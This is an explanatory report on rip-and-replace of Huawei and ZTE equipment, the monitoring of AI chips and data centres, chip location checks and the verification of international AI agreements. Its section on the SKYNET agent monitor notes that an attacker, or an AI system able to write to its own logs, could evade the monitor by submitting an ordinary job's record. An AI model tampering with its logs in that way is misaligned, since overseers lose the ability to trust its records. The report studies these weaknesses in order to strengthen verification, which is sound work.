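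The result reverses if the distrusted maker supplies all three counters. The risk is then 5%, and even replacing them all with counters from a single trusted maker would cut it to 1%. This case is probably closer to most real networks, since operators often buy all the equipment for an area from one company and few put three makers' counters on the same traffic. The example also leaves out spying and sabotage, which may require only one compromised device.

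In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether to make companies disclose the hardware and software components in their products. An operator with access to these disclosures could check whether two counters from different brands contain the same component, which would be useful whichever country the component came from.

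## What removing equipment costs and what it achieves

A ban on new purchases does not remove the equipment that operators already own. The FCC's rip-and-replace programme pays smaller US telephone and internet companies to remove theirs. It is probably the best-documented removal anywhere, because the FCC has to report on it to Congress every 180 days. By June 2026, more than four years after applying, the companies had finished well under half of the projects.

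### Estimates, allocations and payments

American carriers that used Huawei and ZTE equipment tended to be small companies trying to keep costs down, according to Telecoms Tech News. They first asked for $5.6 billion to remove it. The FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | Carriers' first requests |
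| $4.98 billion | Cost estimates that the FCC approved |
| $1.9 billion | Congress's original appropriation |
| $3.08 billion | The gap, which a Treasury loan later filled |
| $1.49 billion | Claims approved for payment by 29 May 2026 |

Because of the shortage, the FCC could allocate each carrier only 39.5% of its approved costs in 2022. Carriers had to find the rest themselves or wait. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. In April 2025 the FCC raised allocations to 100% for carriers with two million customers or fewer.

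The FCC (2026) announced on 4 September that it had repaid the loan, partly with money from a June auction of radio spectrum that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids. The removal still has a cost, because the government could have spent that money on something else.

Payments have been much smaller than the estimates or the allocations. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), approved claims had reached 30% of the estimates by the end of May, less than the original appropriation. This does not show that the loan was unnecessary, because each carrier could draw only on its own allocation, and one that had used up its 39.5% could not spend another's unused money.

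Nobody knows the final cost yet, because carriers have 120 days after their removal deadline to file claims and can ask for another 120. In September the FCC confirmed in *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026) that it would also cover administrative costs from this period, such as legal fees. One larger company, Level 3, got nothing until 2025 because the money had run out. Its allocation covers about 30% of its approved costs, and it has until May 2027 to finish removing its equipment.

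### Slow progress

The number of finished projects went down before it went up:

| Report | Applications certified complete, out of 126 | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 34 | $1.15 billion |
| December 2025 | 13 | $1.34 billion |
| June 2026 | 53 | $1.49 billion |

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) explains that carriers that had certified their work as complete could use the new money to do more, and then had to certify again. No one had put the old equipment back. By June 2026, 12 applications had passed closeout, the FCC's final checks.

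These figures count applications, not companies, so they depend on how each company filed. Viaero Wireless, which serves rural Colorado and Nebraska, has 22 of the 126 applications, and all of them were unfinished in May 2026.

Completion figures also understate how much equipment has been removed, because a project is complete only when the replacement works too. In its May 2026 order on extensions, the FCC noted that Advantage Cellular had removed all its Huawei and ZTE equipment and was waiting for three replacement parts. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of everything but still had months of work left on its new network. For an automated monitor, the date when the old equipment stops reporting matters more than the date when the carrier completes its paperwork, but the FCC publishes no total for equipment that has stopped reporting.

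#### Reasons for the delays

Lack of money was the main early problem. In mid-2025, 42% of carriers reported that it had slowed them down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money* (2025). Once full funding was available, the FCC set a deadline of 8 May 2026 for most carriers, and other problems became more obvious. In the latest reports to the FCC, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported labour shortages, 15% bad weather and 11% trouble with permits or site access.

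Some of the shortages came from the AI boom. Viaero told the FCC that data centres were competing for the power distribution units it needed, and another carrier, WorldCell, could not get servers because of a global shortage of memory chips. Other delays were specific to one network. Gogo provides internet access to aircraft and cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to test everything and then switch over the whole country at once. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska moves equipment by barge and then by helicopter. Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically took 15 months and one took 51. Pine Belt Cellular could not work on one tower until a migratory bird's nest was moved.

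The FCC extended the deadline for 26 companies on 1 May. Half of them cited supply problems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). The FCC expected no further extensions to be necessary, but it granted four more about a month later. Each was for three to six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. Neenan (2026), in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, reported another round in September. The FCC sometimes refuses requests, and in March it turned down two for lack of detail. One was from WorldCell, which reapplied with more evidence and got its extension.

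#### Two lawsuits

Two affiliated companies sued the government for a combined total of more than $430 million. One of them, SI Wireless, which claimed about 11,000 customers, had dismantled its Huawei equipment at 204 cell sites. It had received $24.5 million and wanted another $157 million to rebuild. In May 2026 the US Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case because it belonged in another court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Equipment Removal Lawsuit Gets Tossed by Claims Court* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the FCC owed the money.

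The other company, PTA-FLA, wanted $274 million although it had no customers. It argued that FCC officials had encouraged carriers to remove equipment early and had in effect offered them a contract. The FCC had rejected its application after finding that its network stopped operating in 2014. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed this case too in *Pta-Fla, Inc. v. United States* (2026), ruling that the company had to wait for the full Commission to decide its appeal and then go to a federal appeals court.

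PTA-FLA's claim looks weak, but SI Wireless's complaint, if accurate, describes a danger for any removal programme. A carrier that follows the security advice promptly can be left with a dismantled network and no money to replace it, so the next carrier is safest leaving the suspect equipment running until the payment arrives.

### How the FCC checks that equipment has gone

The FCC needs to know what is inside other companies' networks, and it gets most of its information from those companies. Carriers report on their progress every 90 days and on their spending twice a year. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) sets out what happens at the end:

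1. Within 10 days of its deadline, the carrier certifies whether it has removed, replaced and disposed of all the equipment that was in its network when it applied.
2. It files its remaining claims, then a final report on what it spent.
3. It asks to begin closeout.
4. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which administers the fund, visits the carrier and checks its proof of payment.

Every carrier gets a visit, usually near the end and with advance notice. Each carrier must keep its records for at least ten years, during which the FCC can audit it again.

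How carriers dispose of removed equipment also matters, because someone could install a discarded router in another network. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) reminds carriers that they must prevent this and keep documents to prove they did.

These checks are probably good at catching a carrier that bills for work it has not done. They are weaker at finding equipment that the carrier left off its original list, by mistake or on purpose, because inspectors start from that list. If inspectors visit late, the carrier has already destroyed most of the equipment, and they have mainly documents and empty racks to examine. An independent scan of the network for Huawei and ZTE devices, before and after the work, would help.

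Two small cases show that certifications can be wrong. Texas 10, a carrier that was winding down, certified that it had disposed of all its equipment although it had lost some. According to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026), it had not claimed money for the lost items and cooperated once the FCC found out. It paid $10,000 to settle. Utah Broadband paid $11,000 because it could not confirm that it had destroyed its Huawei equipment properly, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Lost equipment is unlikely to be sending a monitor false readings, but its location is unknown.

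In November 2025 Ernst & Young arranged to inspect six sites belonging to a third company, Stealth Communications, a New York internet provider that had received $38 million from the programme. Stealth let the inspectors into four sites but refused access to the other two, which held 67 pieces of Huawei or ZTE equipment according to its own filings. In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty in *Stealth Communications Services, LLC* (2026). Three weeks earlier, it had given Stealth more time to finish its work. The FCC redacted Stealth's explanation from the public version but says the company offered no evidence for it.

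The refusal does not prove that Stealth was hiding anything. But the $14,000 fine is less than 0.04% of what the company had received, so it alone would hardly deter a carrier with something to hide. The FCC can make a stronger threat, to demand all the money back and bar a company from other subsidies. In March 2026 it also proposed applying its general rules on suspending and excluding companies to the programme (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

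### Estimates for Britain and the European Union

Most of those who have estimated the cost of removing Huawei from European networks had an interest in the result. BT and Vodafone would have to pay for the work. Mobile UK and the GSMA are trade associations for mobile operators, and Huawei is a member of the GSMA. Mobile UK commissioned its estimate from a consultancy, Assembly. Strand Consult, a Danish firm, has long argued for removing Chinese equipment. The British government was defending its own decision to Parliament.

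| Source | Area | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2020 | Britain | Up to £2 billion | Added cost of all its Huawei restrictions, with a delay to 5G of two to three years |
| BT, 2020 | BT's own network | £500 million | Its cost of complying, over five years |
| Vodafone, 2020 | Vodafone's British network | Low single-figure billions of pounds | Removing Huawei within about five years |
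| Assembly for Mobile UK, 2019 | Britain | £4.5–6.8 billion | Lost economic benefits from a delay to 5G of 18 to 24 months |
| GSMA, 2019 | Europe | €55 billion | Added cost of building 5G without Huawei and ZTE |
| Strand Consult, 2019 | Europe | $3.5 billion | Replacing newer equipment early |

The two European estimates differ by a factor of more than ten because they count different costs. About half of the GSMA's total comes from assuming that Ericsson and Nokia would raise prices once they had less competition. Strand Consult left out price rises and also excluded older equipment, since operators would have to replace it for 5G anyway. Excluding older equipment is reasonable, because an operator loses very little by replacing a router in its last year of use. But ignoring price rises altogether makes removal look too cheap, while the GSMA's figure includes a rise that might never happen.

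The American figures suggest that Strand Consult's estimate is too low. The FCC approved $4.98 billion for a group of mostly small carriers, more than Strand Consult allowed for all of Europe. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because American carriers are replacing whole networks, often in remote places, and their estimates include towers, customers' devices and disposal. European operators have more customers per site and often have other equipment to fall back on. Even so, the FCC's figures are better evidence than a forecast, because they come from detailed applications that reviewers checked, and its payments are based on invoices.

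All the European estimates predate the European Commission's 2026 proposal to make removal compulsory. Operators have installed a lot of 5G equipment since 2019, and they can't now count its replacement as part of an upgrade they would have made anyway.

### What the money bought

Removing Huawei or ZTE equipment ends the company's access to a network, which is a benefit to anyone who thinks the Chinese government might one day use that access. The benefit is probably concentrated in a few places. In 2022 CNN reported that the FBI had concluded that Huawei equipment on towers near American missile bases could capture and disrupt military communications. It was unclear whether anyone had used the equipment that way, and Huawei denied that it was capable of this. Viaero, which has towers in that region, told the FCC in March 2026 that it would remove the last of its Huawei equipment by the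 end of the year. Some of the equipment that worried officials most may therefore have stayed in place for four years after the report.

The programme also has large gaps. Congress limited the money to removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, although three other Chinese companies were on the original Covered List (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A carrier that removes a Hikvision camera is therefore not reimbursed. Like the bans, the programme does nothing about break-ins such as Salt Typhoon.

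No published study appears to have measured how much removal lowers the risk of false telemetry. The FCC's performance targets cover how fast it reviews claims and how much it pays out by mistake. It is doing well on both, as reviewers start on a claim within two days on average and less than 0.1% of payments have been improper. But a programme could meet these targets even if the replacement networks were just as easy to compromise as the ones removed.

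A rough calculation shows what a better measure would have to establish. Suppose that the whole programme costs $5 billion, and that a successful attack through this equipment would cost the country $100 billion. If security were the only benefit, removal would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than

5 / 100 = 0.05

or five percentage points over the equipment's remaining life. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, half a percentage point would be enough. Both losses are invented, and the true cost of the security is less than $5 billion because the carriers also get newer networks. People who disagree about rip-and-replace are often disagreeing about these two unknown numbers, which the FCC's reports do nothing to settle.

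Researchers could measure some of this without secret information. Carriers must tell the FCC what they removed and what they bought instead, and the FCC publishes these reports without the confidential details. Where the public versions show enough, researchers could count the networks that went from depending on one maker to depending on another, and so are still exposed to shared-supplier failure. A more direct test would have a friendly team take over a few routers before and after the replacement, falsify their counts, and see how often the carrier noticed.

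### Choosing the equipment at the start

Replacing a sensing layer costs more than choosing it well in the first place, because the buyer pays for a second set of equipment before the first has worn out, and also pays to remove the first. But this doesn't mean that the original choice was foolish. Suppose that a trusted maker's network costs $10 million, a distrusted maker's costs $7 million, and both last ten years. If the government orders the cheaper one out after five years, the buyer has spent $7 million on it, perhaps $2 million on removal, and $5 million on the first half of a replacement's life:

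7 + 2 + 5 = 14

The cheaper network therefore costs $14 million over ten years if the government bans it and $7 million if it doesn't. It is the better bet unless the chance of a ban is more than

(10 − 7) / (14 − 7) = 0.43

or 43%. A small carrier buying from Huawei in 2012 could easily have thought the chance was lower than that. The calculation leaves out service interruptions and, more importantly, the harm from a compromise, much of which would fall on other people.

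If the government pays for the removal and the replacement, the carrier in this example spends $7 million even if its supplier is banned, so it has no financial reason to avoid that risk. The long wait for reimbursement has probably discouraged carriers from relying on it. A government that expects to restrict a supplier could save a lot by warning buyers early, or by paying the $3 million difference at the start.

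An operator can also make later replacement cheaper by keeping measurement separate from the equipment it measures. Otherwise, an operator that stops trusting a router's count may have to replace the whole router. A splitter can copy the light in a fibre-optic cable to a counter from another maker, which lets the operator check the router's totals and replace the counter without interrupting service. The operator needs separate counters only on the links where a false total would do the most damage. A separate counter won't stop the router from copying calls or shutting down, so an operator worried about spying or sabotage might still have to remove the router.

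## Monitoring AI chips and data centres

A large AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, and several kinds of instrument measure their activity. The operator uses the readings to find faults and bill customers. Governments increasingly want similar readings to check that nobody has smuggled the chips or used them against the rules. But the party with the most to hide from these checks may own the building and everything in it, including the instruments.

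### Who makes the instruments

| Instrument | What it reports | Usual makers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | How busy each chip is, and its temperature, memory use and power | The chip's designer, most often Nvidia | The operator, using the designer's software |
| Server management controllers | Temperatures, faults, power and installed firmware | ASPEED of Taiwan for many of the chips, and AMI or the server's maker for the firmware | The operator |
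| Network switches | Traffic between servers and out of the site | Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, often with Broadcom chips | The operator |
| Power meters | Electricity used by a rack, a hall or the whole site | Electrical companies such as Schneider Electric and Vertiv | The operator, or the electricity company for the main meter |
| Software logs | Which jobs ran, when and for whom | The operator, its customers and open-source projects | The operator or the customer |

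A management controller is a small separate computer on a server's circuit board, which administrators use to check and restart the server remotely. Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro concerned this component. Many server brands use the same controller chip and firmware, so one flaw can affect them all. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium reported a flaw that let attackers skip the login on some controllers running AMI's firmware. It affected servers from several makers, and CISA later added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting.

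Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and since buying the network company Mellanox in 2020 it has also sold many of the switches that connect them. An operator who checks Nvidia's chip counters against Nvidia's switches is relying on one company for both readings. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has falsified either. But the power meter is probably more useful for this kind of check than a second Nvidia device, because its maker is usually in a different industry.

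### What a false reading could hide

Someone who steals an AI model copies its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, the copy takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A compromised switch or router could leave the transfer out of its records, like the 3-gigabyte theft from the database server described earlier. The chip counters and the power meter would be little help, because copying a file uses hardly any computing, so the operator would need an independent count of the outgoing traffic.

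An undeclared training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, which makes it harder to hide. The chips' counters rise, the switches carry more traffic and the site uses more electricity. Anyone concealing the run has to falsify all three kinds of reading or give an innocent explanation for the extra activity.

An owner could hide that chips have left a site by keeping them on its inventory or having another device identify itself as the missing chips. Smugglers have seldom needed to do this, because American rules did not require exported chips to report their location. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, although the number is unknown. Tom's Hardware reported one case in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*,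 while Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

Outsiders have found some of these chips without using data from the chips themselves. Bloomberg traced one server rack in a Chinese data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). Researchers also found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026). These fingerprints are evidence of which chips a developer used, but much weaker evidence of where those chips were. Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that an American agency was reviewing in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

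### Monitors that assume accurate records

Similar problems arise for software that watches AI agents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, built a monitor for groups of agents that divide up a task, call tools and pass results to each other. It turns the record of a job into a graph, whose points are the steps and whose links show which step led to which. A neural network then converts the graph into a list of numbers, z. During training on ordinary jobs, the system has learned several typical patterns, c₁, c₂ and so on. It calculates

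score = the smallest of ‖z − c₁‖², ‖z − c₂‖², …

and raises an alarm if the job is too far from every typical pattern. On three public benchmarks the monitor caught most of the bad jobs, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of good ones.

The calculation uses only the records. Zhang and colleagues assume that "workflow measurements collected within an organizational trust boundary are trustworthy", and that an attacker can trick an agent but cannot alter the measurements. For work done by outside organisations, they assume that attestation is available. They treat secure measurement as a separate problem, which is reasonable for research, but anyone who installs the monitor still has to solve it. An attacker who could edit the records could evade the monitor by submitting the graph of an ordinary job. An AI system able to write to its own logs would raise the same problem.

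By contrast, *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes attacks on the measuring equipment among the threats to any test of an AI system. It proposes that a claim about a system should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence the claim depends on. By that rule, a detector's low error rate on benchmarks does little to strengthen a claim if nobody has secured the records the detector reads.

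### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China under American export limits. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned the company over what it called "serious security issues". According to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, stating "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*).

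The regulator's suspicion had some basis in American politics. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export. These could include regular location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Neither the proposed law nor the trackers hidden in shipments show that the chips Nvidia had already sold contained a backdoor, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one in the H20. But Nvidia's denial is hard to verify, for the same reasons that British inspectors could not rule out a backdoor in Huawei's equipment.

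In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The decision suggests that Chinese officials thought the risk was worth taking for some buyers, or that their complaint about the H20 had been partly a way to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. It does not show that the H20 is secure.

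### American proposals to check where chips are

The most discussed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set it out in 2024. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds has come from no further than

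200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a careful regulator would allow a somewhat larger distance. Satellite positioning is less suitable because the signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

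In this test, a cheat can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The inspector's own server times the reply, so the test depends on fewer measurements at the host's site than most checks do. The inspector does have to trust that the chip's key has not been copied, because a smuggler with a copy could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Slow replies are also ambiguous, since either distance or a congested network can cause them.

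CSET compared several methods and concluded that timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, were more robust and feasible than the alternatives, including inventory software and video inspections. It also warned that location checks had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. CSET thinks the checks would mainly generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It wants the landmark servers to be run by a certified third party rather than a company with a stake in the results.

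Chipmakers have been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia has said its chips can already gather the necessary data.

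Critics have argued, as in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without its context. The feasibility objection looks weaker after CSET's study and Foster's account, but the context objection is still strong, because a chip can stay where it should be while a customer in another country uses it over the internet.

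#### Where the proposals stand

The Chip Security Act had not become law by late November 2026, but senators were considering adding it, along with two other chip-security bills, to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and timed messages, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips before it and bring them back afterwards.

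One clause of the bill bars anyone from reading it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. The clause doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, therefore overstates this protection when it quotes the clause and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches.

Moving ahead of Congress, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These providers must use it to prove where their chips are, and a new head of compliance will report to Nvidia's chief executive and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).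 Nvidia presented the changes as stronger oversight of how customers buy, install and access its technology.

This is consistent with what Nvidia told China, because software that customers knowingly install is not a backdoor. But the arrangement is weaker than the one CSET recommended. Nvidia makes the chips, supplies the software that reports on them and earns money from the companies it is checking. An outside body has no independent data unless it inspects the site.

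The Commerce Department has also written new rules on remote access, which particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia plans to apply them to servers worldwide. Such rules require different evidence from location checks, because an inspector has to establish who the customer is, which no sensor in the building measures.

### G42 and Huawei

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, once relied partly on Huawei equipment. American officials worried that Chinese suppliers might give Beijing access to American AI technology at G42. In late 2023, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and press reports at the time said the wider deal committed G42 to removing Chinese equipment.

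In July 2026 the United States relaxed its controls, letting G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42 has nine months to become an American company, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), and critics fear that its computing power could still be rented to Beijing. Core42's chief executive called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

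G42's removal of Chinese equipment appears to have been a condition of trust, but little has been published about how anyone checked it. G42 and the two governments do not seem to have released an inventory of what was removed. The American rip-and-replace programme at least produces reports, site visits and fines. Even a complete removal would deal only with Huawei's access to the network. The critics are concerned about G42's customers, who could rent chips in a building that contained no Chinese equipment.

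### When host and inspector distrust each other

The problem is harder when rivals such as the United States and China make an agreement about AI and each wants to check the other. The inspector fears that the host's devices will report false data, but if the inspector brings its own devices, the host fears they will be used for spying, since a sensor close enough to monitor a training run may also be able to copy the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how to address both fears. Many of the methods it proposes resemble those that nuclear inspectors have used for decades.

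One answer is for both sides to design the device together. Baker and colleagues recommend a design that is as simple as possible, the same for every country and open for anyone to read. Inspectors can then compare the finished chips with a design file that both sides have approved, which is a much better reference than a file from the maker alone. A simple sensor can also use older chips, whose larger circuits are probably easier to check.

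Both sides then need to know that the installed devices match the design. Suppose the inspector delivers 20 identical meters. The host picks 10 at random and takes them apart, then lets the inspector install the rest. If the inspector has hidden a transmitter in three of the 20, the chance that the host dismantles none of those three is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.105

or about 10.5%. If only one meter contains a transmitter, the chance rises to 50%, which might not be good enough for a host with valuable secrets. The host must make the choice after delivery, and nobody should reinstall a dismantled meter, because the host could have altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning every device and taking apart a random sample, with the host watching the manufacture and assembly.

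Once the devices are installed in the host's building, the host could tamper with them. A tamper-evident seal or case shows visible damage if someone opens it but does not prevent tampering, so inspectors have to return and examine a random sample of the seals. The host could also bypass a sealed meter by running a second cable around it, so inspectors need to check the wiring as well. The host can send a representative with them to make sure they look at nothing else.

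A final precaution is to limit what leaves the site. A device might measure a great deal but report only "pass" or "fail". Britain and Norway built an experimental detector for checking nuclear warheads that analysed an object's radiation and displayed only a simple result, so the inspector never saw the secret measurements. The same limit strongly protects an AI model. If a compromised device sent out 1,000 pass-or-fail answers a day and used each one to leak one bit of a one-terabyte model, leaking the whole model would take about 22 million years.

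Even a few leaked bits could reveal whether a secret project exists. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a host who knows which tests will run can work out the expected answers and look for anything extra. They also recommend keeping the devices off the internet, which makes it harder for the devices to send data out and for the inspector to sabotage many of them with one command.

When a device's output is limited to a result such as "pass", the inspector cannot see whether the readings behind it look odd. The secrecy that protects the model can then also conceal that the host has compromised the device, so the inspector is relying almost entirely on the device's design and seals.

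### Four ways to check what the chips are doing

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include reports from the chips themselves, four include separate devices that monitor the chips, and three include re-running a sample of the work. The table lists what each technical method depends on.

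| Method | What the inspector must trust | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chips | The chip, its secret key and its approved software | Power readings, or re-running some of the reported work |
| Network taps | The taps and the map of the cables | An inspection of the cables, or power readings |
| Power measurement | The meters and the estimate of how much power the work needs | The electricity company's meter |
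| Re-running samples | The inspector's own computers | The same calculation on another make of chip |

#### Reports from the chips

Attestation can cover the work an AI chip does as well as the software it runs. The approved software on the chip produces signed certificates showing, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. To prevent the host from deleting an unwelcome certificate, the approved software would have to run a job only if its certificate is recorded. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of the underlying technology with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in a pilot that ran safety tests without exposing confidential information.

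In principle this method gives the inspector the most detail, because it is the only one that reads the code and data directly. It also requires the most trust in the chip's maker. The maker normally decides which software a chip will accept, and although an agreement could transfer that power to the inspector, the maker would still have designed the hardware. In an agreement between the United States and China, a Chinese inspector might have to trust data from Nvidia's chips, and an American inspector might have to trust data from Huawei's.

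Such security features have a poor record even against opponents much weaker than a state. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024 alone. Many hardware flaws are impossible to repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so an agreement that began with insecure chips might have to rely on them for years.

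#### Network taps

A tap is a device that reads the data passing along a cable. Chips in a training run constantly exchange partial results, in a pattern that depends on the model and how the host has divided the work. Inspectors could use taps to record a random sample of this traffic and compare it with what the declared job should produce.

With a network tap, the inspector doesn't have to trust the AI chip, only the tap and whatever analyses its records. But taps miss any traffic on cables the inspector doesn't know about. The fastest links between chips are often inside proprietary hardware, and tapping them would require redesigning that hardware. Taps further from the chips are easier to fit but capture less. They are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key, which could weaken the site's protection against intruders. Nobody has yet fully worked out how to confirm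 from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

#### Power measurement

A power meter is the simplest of these instruments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes power accounting as comparing the electricity a site should use, given its chips, with the electricity it does use. An unexplained excess could mean that there are extra chips or, if the chip count is right, that the declared chips are doing undeclared work.

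Power use is a coarse measure of how much computing a site does. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading model in 2023, uses about 10 megawatts. If the inspector's estimate of expected power use could be wrong by 5%, the host could hide about 500 extra kilowatts, enough to run roughly 500 chips full time. The host can also exaggerate how much power the declared work needs, perhaps by deliberately running it inefficiently, so Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. They conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing, and that this amount will become harder to accept as developers need less computing for the same result.

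The method's advantage is its good outside checks. The electricity company's meter measures the same current further upstream, and the site's cooling equipment has to remove nearly all of that energy as heat. Both checks can fail. A state may own the electricity company, and a site with its own generators may need no outside supply.

#### Re-running samples

The last method is to repeat part of the work. During training, the host saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector picks an interval at random, starts from the earlier copy, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the later copy. If 10% of the intervals are false and the inspector re-runs 44 of them, the chance of choosing only accurate ones is

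0.9⁴⁴ = 0.0097

or about 1%. The calculation assumes that re-running a false interval always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might be able to construct copies that pass the test although the declared training never took place, and that defeating these fakes needs further tests.

The inspector re-runs the work on a separate group of computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and guard these machines while the host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and limits the data that leaves. This works only if the machines are trustworthy. If the inspector uses the same make of chip as the host, one backdoor could affect both the original result and the check. The inspector could repeat some work on a different make of chip or simulate the suspect chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation could take around 10,000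 times as much computing, which limits it to very small tests.

Re-running also checks only what the host has declared. A host could accurately report one training run and conduct another on chips it said were idle. Baker and colleagues therefore pair the method with power measurement.

### Sites that contain no sensors

None of these methods detects chips in a building that the inspector does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection of such sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which searched only for large sites and found facilities containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them and another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to a mixture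 of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

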